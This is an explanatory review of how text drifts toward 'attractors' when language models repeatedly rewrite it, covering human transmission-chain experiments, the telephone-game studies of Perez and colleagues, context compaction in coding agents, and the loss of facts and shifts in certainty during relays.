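# Attractor dynamics when language models repeatedly rewrite text, and what they predict for agents that rewrite their own memory

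## What is a transmission chain of language-model text, and what counts as an attractor?

A large language model is a program that writes text in response to text. Its output is now often read next by another model, or by the same model at a later time, instead of by a person. A transmission chain is the sequence of texts produced when each model in a line rewrites the text it receives from the previous one and passes it on, as in the children's game of telephone. Biases that barely show in one rewrite can add up over many. Texts that start out very different often become similar in style, certainty, stance or topic, and researchers call the state they move toward an "attractor".

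The subject now matters in practice because of AI agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a task. Many agents keep notes from one session to the next, and the model that reads those notes also rewrites them. This makes the notes a transmission chain, and they may drift the way retold stories do. Psychologists ran transmission chains on people about a century before anyone ran them on models.

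### Retelling in people

The design comes from Frederic Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist whose book *Remembering* appeared in 1932. As Wagoner recounts in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology* (2015), Bartlett gave people unfamiliar material, most famously the Native American folk tale *War of the Ghosts*. A participant read the story twice and wrote it out from memory about 15 minutes later. In the method of repeated reproduction, the same person then wrote it out again at growing intervals, in one case ten years later. In serial reproduction, a second person read the first person's version and wrote it out after 15 to 30 minutes, and a third person then worked from the second's version.

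The tale ends with a young man's death, when "something black" comes out of his mouth. In one chain this became a black thing that rushed out, then a great black thing that flew out, then a soul, then a spirit leaving the world. In the last version the man simply dies, with no mention of a spirit. Each change led to the next, since a thing that flies from a dying man's mouth is easily read as his soul. In a chain of drawings, an Egyptian hieroglyph of an owl became a black cat after one participant reversed and doubled the curve of the wing and later ones took it for a tail. Names and numbers rarely lasted more than a few reproductions, and participants either dropped puzzling details or explained them. Wagoner notes that many of the same changes appeared when one person retold the story repeatedly, though they were less dramatic.

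Bartlett remarked that "the final product approaches stability", as Ost and Costall quote him in *Misremembering Bartlett*. In *Experiments on Remembering* (1995), a reprinted chapter of his 1932 book, he described stories and designs reaching a "conventionalised" form that varies from group to group.

This is easy to overinterpret. Bartlett conceded that laboratory conditions favour abbreviation, and his book includes several cases of very accurate recall, including a woman who recalled two proper names from *War of the Ghosts* after about ten years. Ost and Costall argue that the textbook version of Bartlett, in which memory is always a reconstruction and therefore unreliable, is itself a product of serial reproduction. Bartlett's own summaries dropped the qualifications, later authors worked from those summaries, and the shortened account has hardly changed since.

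The anthropologist Dan Sperber and his successors developed cultural attraction theory to explain why stories and customs stay recognisable for generations although people copy them badly. In *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (2014), Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber argue that transmission partly preserves content and partly constructs it. If a lecturer misspells a word on the board, a student who knows the word will write it correctly in her notes, whereas pure copying would pass the error on. When people reconstruct in similar ways, different inputs come out more alike, and the shared form stays stable even though no single copy is faithful.

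An attractor in this theory is a statistical pattern. *What are cultural attractors?* (Buskell, 2017) quotes Sperber's insistence that it "does not physically 'attract' anything". Identifying an attractor describes where versions cluster but doesn't explain why. For the word "red", one cause is human colour vision, which leads learners toward much the same central shade whatever samples they saw.

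Buskell also found that researchers had been using "attractor" in four senses: a pattern in how individuals transform what they receive, a point around which versions cluster, a version that grows more frequent, and an equilibrium at which the mix of versions settles. The same system can have different attractors under different senses. In a simple model of smoking habits, learners shift whatever habit they pick up toward 5 or 25 cigarettes a day, but they also prefer to learn from people who smoke 10. The population gathers around 5 and 25 without that preference, but at 10 if the preference is strong enough, even though no learner shifts the habit toward 10. In a plain chain of model text, each step has only one parent text, so this complication doesn't arise. It would arise in any system that generates several drafts and keeps the one it scores highest.

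### The same design with models

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, carried Bartlett's design over to language models. Their chains follow the rule

text(i+1) = LLM(instruction, text(i))

where text(0) is a passage by a human author and the instruction might be to rephrase the text without changing its meaning. One application of the rule is a step. Each step uses a fresh instance of the model, which has no access to earlier steps except through the text in front of it. Perez and colleagues define an attractor in the equilibrium sense, as the point to which this repeated process may eventually converge.

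Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, write the rule in a form that makes its randomness explicit:

s(t+1) ~ T(s(t) | C)

The next text s(t+1) is a random draw from a distribution that depends only on the current text s(t) and a fixed constraint C, such as an instruction. In the experiments, C was an instruction to share the important parts of the message with the next AI agent, and each chain ran for 100 steps. Each step was a separate call with no stored history, so the text was the chain's "sole memory".

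In a transmission chain, the model's parameters stay fixed and only the text changes. This differs from experiments in which researchers train each new model on the output of the last. That training changes the parameters from one generation to the next, and the model's rarer kinds of output can disappear.

The fixed instruction matters because it makes every step apply the same rule. Other designs change the instruction between steps. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, ran six-stage chains in which the instruction moved from planning to writing to two rounds of review and revision, with a person at some stages. Stories that began from a human plan stayed more diverse through the later AI stages. The starting plan still affected the stories after six steps under changing instructions, which is a reason to be careful about inferring long-run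 behaviour from short chains.

The definition also doesn't require a chain to drift. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) reports relays in which models had to re-encode a set of facts faithfully. The telephone effect was absent with a strong model but appeared with a weaker one, to a degree that depended on the message format. When the experimenters planted an error in the weaker model's chains, it survived in 83 to 100 percent of them, whatever the format. This is close to the pure copying that Claidière and colleagues contrast with reconstruction, and it keeps mistakes along with everything else.

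### Fixed points, cycles, basins and long-run distributions

Suppose first that the model always picks the most probable next word, so that a given text always produces the same rewriting. If there is also a ceiling on length, only finitely many texts are possible. The chain must then at some point return to a text it has already produced, and from there it repeats itself. (The argument gives no hint of how long this takes.) Two outcomes are possible:

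- A **fixed point** is a text that rewriting leaves unchanged. Under an instruction to correct the spelling, "The cat sat on the mat" comes back as it went in.
- A **cycle** is a small set of texts that rewriting visits in turn. "She bought a car" becomes "She purchased a vehicle", and the next step turns it back.

The **basin** of an attractor is the set of starting texts whose chains end at that attractor. If a furious complaint, a pleading one and an icy one all end up as the same courteous request for a refund, the three letters are in the same basin.

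In practice, models usually sample each word by computing a probability for every candidate and drawing one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks something other than the most likely word. The same text can therefore be rewritten in different ways, and a chain may leave even a form that rewriting usually preserves. There is generally no single final text, but the proportion of time the chain spends on each kind of text can become stable.

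A toy case with invented numbers shows why. Let a text be in one of two states, "The drug may help" or "The drug helps". At each step the cautious version loses its "may" with probability 0.3, and the confident version gains one with probability 0.1. Suppose a thousand chains all start out cautious. At first many more of them lose the "may" than gain it, but as cautious texts grow scarce, so do the losses. The two flows balance when 75 percent of chains are confident and 25 percent cautious, because 0.3 × 25 equals 0.1 × 75. Individual chains go on flipping, yet the shares no longer move. That 75/25 split is the **stationary distribution**, the long-run spread of states that further steps leave unchanged. In general it is the distribution π for which

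π(y) = Σₓ π(x) · P(x → y)

where P(x → y) is the probability that one step turns text x into text y. The starting point washes out quickly here. The gap between chains that began cautious and chains that began confident shrinks by a factor of 0.6 per step, and after ten steps it is below one percentage point.

Claidière and colleagues give a similar calculation for a population of speakers. They imagine the Latin word "data" entering English with two pronunciations, "dar-ta" and "day-ta". Each reinforces itself equally, but hearing "dar-ta" leads people to say "day-ta" far more often than the reverse, because "day-ta" fits English better. If "day-ta" starts as one pronunciation in a thousand, the shares settle after 40 steps at 86 percent "day-ta" and 14 percent "dar-ta", so the less favoured form never dies out.

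Sampling also makes a basin harder to define. If every word always has some chance of being selected, a chain can in principle get from any text to any other, so it has at most one stationary distribution. But a chain may stay among texts of one kind for far longer than any experiment lasts, and for practical purposes such a region is an attractor with its own basin. Most studies look for attractors in properties of the text rather than its exact wording. Perez and colleagues, for example, track toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, any of which can hold steady while the sentences keep changing.

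### What the model can still read

The rule above is a **replace update**, in which each new text overwrites the old one. Bartlett's serial method worked the same way, since each participant after the first read only the previous person's version. If a name drops out at step 3, the model at step 4 can recover it only by guessing.

Under an **append update**, each new text joins the earlier ones in the model's input. At step 4, the model can read the original and every version since, so it can still copy a name that a later version dropped. It may also imitate the earlier outputs, which show how the text has been changing.

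Dialogue is an append update with two writers. Two model instances take turns, and each receives the whole conversation so far before it writes the next message. When both are instances of the same model, this is called self-play. The conversation usually starts from an opening message rather than a source text to preserve, and that message gets further back as the conversation grows.

Append and dialogue updates cannot continue indefinitely, because a model's context window limits how much input it can accept. When the window fills, some text has to be removed.

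### An agent that rewrites its own notes

Agents often reach this limit. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that most popular coding agents share, with OpenAI's Codex as the main example. The agent's working state begins with standing instructions and a list of tools. The agent adds the user's message and sends the whole state to the model. It then adds the model's reply, runs any tools the reply calls for, such as to read a file or run a test, adds the results, and calls the model again. The loop continues until a reply requests no further tools, and every update up to that point only adds to the state.

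When the state approaches the limit, the agent has the model summarise the history and replaces the history with the summary, a process called context compaction. The raw log, the unedited record of the session, usually remains in storage, but the agent no longer works from it, mainly because of the cost. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that deriving a fresh 100,000-token summary (a token is a word or piece of a word) from an 800,000-token history would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the agent would have to do this for every query. With compaction, the next summary is made from a state that contains the previous one, so a session with many compactions is a replace chain with new material arriving between the steps. Codex shows users a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

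Some systems instead compact by selection, dropping old messages or pruning tool outputs and leaving the rest unchanged. Selection can lose facts, but a summary can also reword them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses both approaches.

Even one compaction can lose a great deal of information. Tirmazi and colleagues placed 15,000 items in the context of Anthropic's compaction service and specified that the result would be used only to answer whether a given item was on the list. After compaction, the error rate was close to that of random guessing, and they used a control experiment to trace the errors to the compaction. In their theory, a single compaction is the most favourable case, since later ones can only discard more. This result does not show whether the remaining wording also moves in some preferred direction, and they list repeated compaction as an open problem.

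The same pattern recurs on a longer timescale when an agent has persistent memory, meaning text that it stores in one session and reads in later ones. At the start of a session the agent reads its notes, then it acts, and at the end it writes the notes again, often merging older entries into shorter or more general ones (consolidation). In symbols,

m(t+1) = W(m(t), o(t))

where m(t) is the memory at the start of session t, o(t) is whatever the session added (user requests, tool results, successes and failures), and W is the writing step, a model working under some instruction about what to keep. W may replace the old notes, append to them, or do some of each.

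W makes this process resemble a transmission chain, because in each session the same model, under much the same instruction, works on text that it largely wrote itself. The process falls between Bartlett's two methods. One writer produces every version, as in repeated reproduction, but each session starts with only the notes, as in serial reproduction. If a session adds nothing, so that o(t) is empty, and W rewrites the notes in full, the update reduces to m(t+1) = W(m(t)), which is the telephone game.

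## How is an attractor measured, and what did the telephone-game experiments find?

By 2023, Acerbi and Stubbersfield had run telephone chains on a language model and found biases resembling those of human retellers. Perez and colleagues, who presented their work in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, added a way to estimate where a chain is heading and how much of its starting point survives. Later studies of text and program code have built on this method. Perez and colleagues tested six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B), none newer than mid-2024, so their results for particular models are more dated than their method.

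### The experiment

Each chain began with one of 20 human-written texts (five scientific abstracts, ten news articles and five social media comments) and ran for 50 steps under one of three instructions. Under "rephrase", the model had to reword the text without changing its meaning. Under "take inspiration", it had to write a new, original text inspired by the one it received. Under "continue", it had to continue the text and passed on only the continuation, so the starting text's wording left the chain after one step. Five repeats of every combination produced 1,800 chains and 90,000 texts.

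Perez and colleagues scored every text automatically on four properties, and chose starting texts that covered a wide range on each. Toxicity is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely the text is to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. Positivity is a sentiment score from −1 to 1, based on a list of words with emotional ratings. Difficulty is the Gunning-Fog index, which uses sentence length and the share of long words to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs. Length is the number of characters. None of these scores measures whether the text has kept its meaning.

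One starting text is a furious comment in which a Vietnam veteran tells another user "You are certainly no friend of mine" and calls him an arrogant, hypocritical blowhard. After 50 steps of "rephrase", GPT-3.5 had turned it into a calm message ending a friendship because the other person won't apologise. The "take inspiration" chain produced a paragraph on empathy and authentic connection, and the "continue" chain produced a farewell to a dead friend, whose "spirit will forever be alive in our hearts". Even the "rephrase" chain changed the meaning, since the veteran had said the two were not friends.

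### Position and strength

To put a number on this kind of drift, Perez and colleagues took the 100 chains for each model and instruction (20 starting texts, five repeats) and fitted a straight line for each property:

final = I + s × initial

Here "initial" is the property's value in the human text, "final" is its value after 50 steps, I is the intercept and s is the slope. If s is 0, the final value is the same on average whatever the initial value was. If s is 1 and I is 0, the text keeps its initial value on average.

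Now suppose that another 50 steps follow and that the same line describes them too. The new value is I + s × (I + s × initial). After k blocks of 50 steps, the value is

x(k) = L + sᵏ × (x(0) − L), where L = I / (1 − s)

Solving x = I + s × x gives L, the one value that the line leaves unchanged. If s is between −1 and 1, sᵏ shrinks toward zero and the chain approaches L from any starting value. Perez and colleagues call L the attractor's position and 1 − s its strength. They chose this definition over Bayesian iterated learning, which explains convergence by the learners' prior beliefs, partly to avoid assuming that language models have priors the way people do.

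In an invented example for positivity, I = 0.48 and s = 0.2, so the attractor's position is 0.48 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.6 and its strength is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 reaches 0.48 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.38 after 50 steps and 0.556 after 100. Its distance from 0.6 falls from 1.1 to 0.22 and then to 0.044, so each block of 50 steps removes 80 percent of the remaining distance.

The strength depends on the chain's length, so strengths from chains of different lengths are not comparable. If the chain in the example closes the same fraction of the gap at every step, that fraction is about 3 percent, and a researcher who stopped at step 10 would report a strength of 0.28 instead of 0.8. A strength near 1 also doesn't show whether the starting value's influence disappeared in the first step or the fortieth. Finally, the formula assumes that a second 50 steps would work like the first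 50, although the first 50 began with human prose and the second would begin with the model's own.

### What happened to the texts

The fitted slope was between −1 and 1 for all 72 combinations of model, instruction and property, so all of them had an attractor by this definition. The definition is easy to meet, and the differences in attractor strength are more informative.

"Continue" produced the strongest attraction and "rephrase" the weakest. Perez and colleagues estimate that "continue" exceeded "take inspiration" by 0.08 to 0.28 on the strength scale, and that "take inspiration" exceeded "rephrase" by 0.04 to 0.24. These are 95 percent credible intervals, so each has a 95 percent probability of containing the true difference if the statistical model is right. They attribute this order to how much freedom each instruction leaves.

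But "continue" also discards the text it was given, so it differs from "rephrase" in more than freedom. So they ran a further experiment with Llama3-8B in which every chain had the "take inspiration" task and only the permitted amount of change varied, from "very minor" through "moderate" to "radical". Attraction in toxicity, positivity and difficulty grew as more change was allowed. Length was the exception, which makes sense because an instruction to make radical changes does little to specify how long the result should be. This is better evidence for the effect of open-endedness than the comparison of the three tasks. It still doesn't separate how fast chains move from where they end up, since chains that make small changes might arrive at the same place if they ran for several hundred steps.

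Toxicity had the strongest attractors of the four properties, and its values converged within a few steps to a narrow peak near zero. The slope for toxicity probably depends mostly on the five social media comments, since abstracts and news reports are rarely abusive. But when Perez and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 starting texts on Llama3-8B, they got similar attractor strengths and positions for nearly every property and instruction. Rewording the instructions also made little difference.

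Positivity changed less. Under "rephrase", the spread of scores stayed close to that of the starting texts, while the two freer instructions moved the attractor up by between 0.1 and 0.5 on the scale from −1 to 1. A single sentiment score records only the balance between positive and negative words, so it can miss a rise in both. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), language models that edited essays increased positive wording by 37 to 54 percent and negative wording by 24 to 38 percent.

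In the plots, GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B shorten texts on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B lengthen them. The statistical analysis found no reliable difference between models in the position of the attractor for either length or difficulty, but this is not evidence that the positions are the same.

That null result is weak evidence that there is no effect. The analysis appears to have assumed that each effect was within a unit or two of zero, which for length means a character or two. The resulting intervals are about as wide as that assumption alone would make them.

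Llama3-70B and GPT-4o-mini showed weaker attraction than GPT-3.5, Llama3-8B and Mixtral-8x7B. When Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B took turns in the same chain, the attractor was often but not always between those of the two models run alone.

Raising the temperature strengthened attraction under "rephrase" and "take inspiration" but not under "continue". Perez and colleagues suggest that randomness weakens the constraints imposed by a restrictive instruction but has little effect when the instruction is already open-ended.

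Perez and colleagues also compared two instruction-trained models with their base versions, which were trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The instruction-trained versions settled on shorter and more difficult texts, and their attraction was stronger for toxicity and weaker for difficulty. The researchers guess that instruction training strengthens attraction where human preferences are strong and uniform, and weakens it where people disagree. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), a newer comparison, gives an example in which a human, a base model and a further-trained model each continued the same uncanny story. Emotionally charged narration made up 49 percent of the human's continuation, 42 percent of the base model's and 17 percent of the further-trained model's.

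For anyone choosing a model, the most practical finding is that results after one step can be misleading. In "take inspiration" chains from one of the 20 starting texts, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's after the first step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's was much less toxic. One starting text shows that such a reversal can happen, but not how common it is. More broadly, in most combinations, the spread of each property moved further from its first-step spread as the chain went on, though this happened less often under "rephrase". Difficulty, for example, changed little after a single rewrite but dramatically over many.

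### Where a straight line misleads

A strength near 1 means only that the starting value no longer predicts the final one. Suppose a program ignores its input and prints a text with a random positivity score. The fitted line is flat, so the program gets the maximum strength of 1, even though its outputs are scattered over the whole scale. The table shows this case and some other invented ones, all with starting values spread evenly from −1 to 1.

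| What happens to the texts | Slope s | Position | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| All move most of the way to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Each gets a random score, whatever its start | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Half end at −0.8 and half at 0.8, by chance | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative starts end at −0.8, positive starts at 0.8 | 1.2 | none | −0.2 |
| Nothing changes | 1 | none | 0 |

Positivity split into two peaks for both Llama models, so the two cases with a pair of end states matter here. If chance decides which peak a chain joins, the formula gives an attractor between the peaks, at a value that hardly any text has. If where a chain starts decides it, there are two basins, and the slope can exceed 1, which counts as having no attractor. Perez and colleagues report a lower positivity attractor for Llama3-8B than for most of the other models, and that figure may partly be an average of two peaks. They put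 all 50 texts of every chain online, so this could be checked.

The random case matters for interpreting the temperature result because more randomness can weaken the link to the starting text, which would raise the strength score even if nothing pulls the chain toward any particular value. To distinguish this from a real pull, one has to check whether the final values are bunched together, as they clearly are for toxicity.

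The same problem affects a version of the measure that works one step at a time. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tracked how far a model's word probabilities departed from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, over eight turns in which new requests increasingly conflicted with the original instructions. They fitted

change = a + b × current value

and estimated the equilibrium as −a/b. This is Perez and colleagues' line in another form, with s = 1 + b. Dongre and colleagues interpret a negative b as a restoring force that pulls the model back. But if the value at each turn were an independent random draw around a fixed average, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and the fit would give b = −1 with no force at work. For Llama-3.1-70B they obtained −1.05, and for GPT-4.1 −0.96. Their data do support the more modest claim that the departure stayed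 bounded over eight turns.

Fitting a line from start to finish also misses abrupt changes along the way. In one "continue" chain about making xiangqi (Chinese chess) accessible to disabled players, Mistral-7B's output went from 12 hashtags at step 13 to 283 at step 14. By step 45 it was little more than hashtags with short descriptions. Perez and colleagues removed the hashtags before their main analysis and discussed the collapse separately.

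They tested the method's predictions by estimating the attractors' positions and strengths from only the first ten steps of each chain, then comparing these estimates with the texts' scores at step 50. The scores had moved toward the predicted positions, and their spread seemed to match the predicted strengths. However, they judged the fit by eye, gave no error figure, and did not compare their predictions with the simplest forecast, that scores would not change after step ten.

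*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) sets a stricter standard. A set of chains counts as having an attractor only if it passes four tests:

- chains remain in the same basin late in the run;
- they return to it, or stay in it, more than chance would produce;
- the result holds when a different program converts the texts into numbers for comparison;
- the chains contract, re-enter the region after leaving it, or collapse.

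A separate criterion is that the state at step 10 must predict the final basin at least 70 percent of the time, for prompt families not used to fit the predictor.

### Evidence from newer models

Every study of models from 2025 and 2026 has changed the experimental design, so there are no directly comparable new measurements of the attractors' positions and strengths. The new results are still relevant to the main finding that open-ended instructions strengthen attraction.

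*Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a tightly constrained task, in which GPT-5.5 revised 50 scientific abstracts ten times each. The prompt told the model to preserve every claim and number, leave good sentences alone and avoid needless synonyms. At temperature zero, the first revision changed about 6 percent of the text on average, and every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after 2.6 revisions on average. Wu and colleagues describe this as relaxation toward an equilibrium that the model prefers. But each abstract stopped at its own final version, still about its own paper, and they did not measure whether the abstracts had become more alike. A chain can settle on a final text that still depends on its starting text, and on Perez and colleagues' scale such a chain could have an attractor strength close to zero. The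 results also suggest that a tight instruction can stop drift early, not just slow it.

The opposite extreme is an instruction with no source text. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small OLMo model, using requests as bare as "Write a story". Some combination of a lighthouse, a keeper and the name Elias appeared in 66.6 percent of them. These are single outputs, not chains, but they show how narrow a model's defaults can be when nothing else constrains the text. "Continue" chains may approach that condition as they move further from the original text.

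Ordinary rewriting falls between these extremes. *Voice Under Revision* is a study of personal narratives rewritten once by newer models.

*Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet reduced the variation between texts in 78 percent of 58 stylistic features, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74 percent and GPT-5.4 in 60 percent, even under prompts meant to preserve the author's voice. With Claude Sonnet, the overall spread of the texts shrank by 9 percent. Later rewrites may change much less than the first, as they did for Wu and colleagues, so compounding that figure over many steps would be a mistake.

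In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating the "rephrase" condition. They had GPT-4o-mini and three small open models rephrase single sentences for 50 steps, and counted distinct sentences instead of scoring properties. Different models returned to different wordings. When they alternated GPT-4o-mini with the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash, some sentences still recurred. Two wordings of the instruction gave similar results, much as Perez and colleagues had found.

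Perez and colleagues did not compare their results with random change over the same number of steps. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) made this comparison for computer programs in *Mutation Without Variation*. They had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite alter a small program 300 times in a row, accepting every valid change, with 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. They then reduced each program to a skeleton that keeps its structure but not its details, so that "turn left if there is a wall" and "turn right if there is a wall" count as the same form. In 87 percent of chains, more than 93 percent of the changes led back to a skeleton that had already appeared. A conventional program that swaps in random pieces of code did not converge to a comparable degree. Some repetition is inevitable in such a small programming language, so the result would not be convincing without this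 baseline. The rate of convergence varied with the wording and the model, but convergence persisted.

Results from newer models are another reason to distrust one-step tests. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), the rate at which a Claude 4.5 model distorted certainty in medical texts rose from 20 percent after one rewrite to 40 percent after five.

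## What happens to facts, certainty and viewpoints when text is relayed many times?

Perez and colleagues' scores, such as toxicity and length, could hold steady while a chain lost every name and number. Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked the content in five studies, on facts, certainty, viewpoints, political arguments and emotion. All five used Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google model, at temperature 1, with 100 chains per condition. After the hundredth and last step, the model rewrote the result for a human reader. For each topic, about 200 people then read either original texts or relayed ones.

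The relay instruction tells each agent to share "the important parts" with the next, which means leaving out the rest. Some loss at every step is therefore part of the task, and this matters for everything that follows.

### Which facts survive

In the first study, Ghafouri and Ferrara started with an invented 195-word news article about the city of Riverside's plan to renovate three libraries for $4.7 million. They marked 26 details in it and checked which ones remained as the chain went on. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. After 100 steps, an average of 8.8 details remained, and the text had shrunk to about 50 words.

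| Kind of detail | Number tracked | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Place name | 1 | still in every chain at step 100 |
| Organisation, sum of money, quantities | 5 | half-life over 100 steps |
| Vote count, dates, people's names | 8 | half-life of 7 to 57 steps |
| Percentages, duration, quotes, claims, hedges | 12 | half-life of 1 to 3 steps |

The half-life is the step by which half the details of that kind have gone. For hedges and claims it was a single step.

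This order is plausible, but it comes from one article, and some kinds of detail have only one or two examples. The perfect score for place names means that "Riverside" always survived, and it would be hard to report a city's library plan without naming the city. Both hedges were in sentences about objections to the plan, so a chain that dropped the objections dropped the hedges too.

Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the chain deletes information and does not replace it. The relayed version they gave to human readers contradicts this in two places. It gives January 2024 as the start of the project, although the article gave no year, and it includes a warning of budget overruns of up to 40 percent, a figure that originally described a 2019 parks project. The warning about overruns came from a councilman who had voted against the plan, but the relayed version omits his name and presents the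 warning as a fact about the project.

People who read the original answered 81 percent of factual questions correctly, compared with 42 percent for those who read the relayed version. Almost nobody in the second group knew how many jobs the project would create or who had objected to the timeline, because their text contained neither fact. Support for the project was about the same in both groups.

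*Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2023) tested which kinds of story content ChatGPT tends to keep, using the material from five earlier experiments on people. The prompt asked for a shorter summary and allowed the model to omit information. Each experiment had five chains of three steps.

Like people, the model was more likely to keep negative events, social information, threats, biologically strange events and details that fitted gender stereotypes. The bias was strongest for threats. Statements that a product might injure someone survived at a rate about 52 percentage points higher than other statements about the product, while the gap for stereotypes was about 6 points. The model also tended to interpret ambiguous events negatively, so a man who "takes" an old woman's bag became a thief more often than a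 helper.

In the original stereotype experiment, human retellers at first kept more of the details that went against the stereotype, and the preference reversed later in the chain, but ChatGPT favoured the stereotype from the first step. Acerbi and Stubbersfield used short chains because most of the change in their pretests happened at the first step, so their results are stronger evidence that ChatGPT is biased when it summarises than that the bias accumulates. They did not test other prompts.

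### A floor or an attractor?

Ghafouri and Ferrara call the plateau at about nine details an attractor. An attractor draws in chains from many starting points, but this study started every chain with all 26 details. A lost detail can return only by a guess, so the count can fall but hardly ever rise. The study didn't test whether a chain starting with five details would climb to nine, which it could do only by making up details.

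A plateau can also appear with no pull at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 17 of the details have a half-life of 3 steps and the other nine have a half-life of 500. The expected number left after t steps is

17 × 2^(−t/3) + 9 × 2^(−t/500)

This gives 8.9 details after 20 steps and 7.8 after 100. The chain keeps losing details, but so slowly that a graph would look like a steep fall to a stable level. That level depends on how many durable details the article contained. Showing that nine is an attractor would require articles that start with very different numbers of details and all end near nine.

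The extra step for human readers has the same problem. It changed the average from 8.7 details to 8.8, and Ghafouri and Ferrara take this as evidence that the information state is stable. But the model had no access to the article then, so it could not have restored any missing details.

Length is a more promising candidate for an attractor, because it can increase or decrease. The library article shrank, but a 37-word post about changing jobs, from the emotion study, had grown to about 60 words by the time human readers saw it. The relayed version adds invented details about an "Immersion" phase of onboarding and a search for housing near a light rail line, and it turns the writer's last day at the old job into the start date of the new one. This is a single example, but it shows that asking for the important parts can make a very short text longer.

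In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English documents of 100 to 200 words into another language and back, 100 times, without asking them to shorten anything. The documents were 150 book summaries, 150 film scripts and 150 news articles. The main models were Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, both small and now old. To measure accuracy, the researchers split each version into separate claims and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check them against the original.

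On the news articles, Llama lost accuracy more than four times as fast when translating through Thai as through French. The worst case was a chain that mixed Llama and Mistral and translated through French, Thai, Chinese and German in every round. About 5 percent of its claims still matched the original after ten rounds, and 4 percent after 100. Its accuracy also plateaued, but only because almost no accurate claims remained after the first ten rounds.

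Facts in these chains often turned into different claims. One article began with a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell on a bend and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. By round 100 of a Thai chain, the car's value had become $50,000 in compensation, received by a small car after a rock hit it and caused an explosion. When Mohamed and colleagues had models rephrase 30 news articles instead of translating them, accuracy fell more steadily and had not clearly levelled off after 100 steps.

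### Certainty moves toward the middle

Ghafouri and Ferrara's second study is much better evidence for an attractor, because its chains approached the final value from both above and below. They wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, describing the link as "speculative" in the most cautious text and "mathematical fact" in the most confident. A model scored each version's assertiveness from 0 (fully hedged) to 10 (absolutely certain).

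The ten texts' average scores began between 2.4 and 7.2 and ended close to 4.4, and their range shrank from 4.81 points to 0.60. The gap between the five more cautious texts and the five more confident ones fell from 3.06 points to 0.25. If we treat the ratio of the final gap to the initial one as the slope in Perez and colleagues' formula, the slope is about 0.08 and the attractor's strength is about 0.92.

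Random scatter can also produce a high strength, as the earlier examples showed, so it matters whether individual chains ended close together. Ghafouri and Ferrara report that the final gap of 0.25 points was 0.45 standard deviations. The standard deviation was therefore about 0.56 points, so the individual chains did bunch around the middle.

They also suggest that the chains weakened assertive texts more than they strengthened hedged ones, since the three most assertive texts lost 2.27 points on average while the two most hedged gained 1.70. But the assertive texts started further from 4.4, so an equally strong pull toward 4.4 from both directions would produce the same asymmetry.

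Hedges vanished almost at once in the library article, which ought to make a text sound more confident, yet the most confident sweetener texts became less so. These results are compatible because the library study measures whether particular phrases survive, while the sweetener study scores the tone of the remaining text. Removing "perhaps theoretically possible" makes a text sound more certain, while removing "undeniably" and "irrefutable fact" makes it sound less certain. All of these phrases comment on a claim without adding to it, so a model can drop them and still pass on what seems important.

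One of the relayed texts fits this explanation well. It began by declaring that sweeteners are "undeniably the superior substitutes for sugar" and ended as a plain sentence about people using them to cut calories and manage their weight. Ghafouri and Ferrara write that the chains added uncertainty markers to overconfident text, but this final sentence contains none and sounds less confident only because the exaggeration was removed.

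Cutting explains only part of this, because relaying also added claims. One of the hedged texts originally said only that people's preferences "might simply shift elsewhere". After relaying, it cited "recent research" and explained that people who save calories with sweeteners typically eat more later in the day. So two texts that had moved toward the same level of certainty now gave different advice, one that sweeteners help and the other that they may not.

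Readers found both relayed texts more credible than the originals. On a scale of 1 to 7, credibility rose from 3.78 to 4.42 for the hedged text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for the assertive one. Ghafouri and Ferrara see a risk that relayed text gains authority as it loses substance. That may happen, but the originals in this test were so heavily exaggerated that readers might have found almost any ordinary sentence more credible. A test with naturally written originals would be more informative.

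We also don't know how much the value of 4.4 depends on the model, the instruction and the subject. *From 'May' to 'Is'* covers five other models, most of which were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty of a sentence as to lower it. The sentences came from scientific findings and radiology reports, and half of the radiology sentences were chosen because they contained a hedge or similar marker. If models default to moderate confidence, they should mostly make cautious sentences more certain, so this result fits the sweetener study. The build-up over five rewrites mentioned earlier occurred only in the radiology sentences. In the scientific sentences, most of the change came with the first rewrite.

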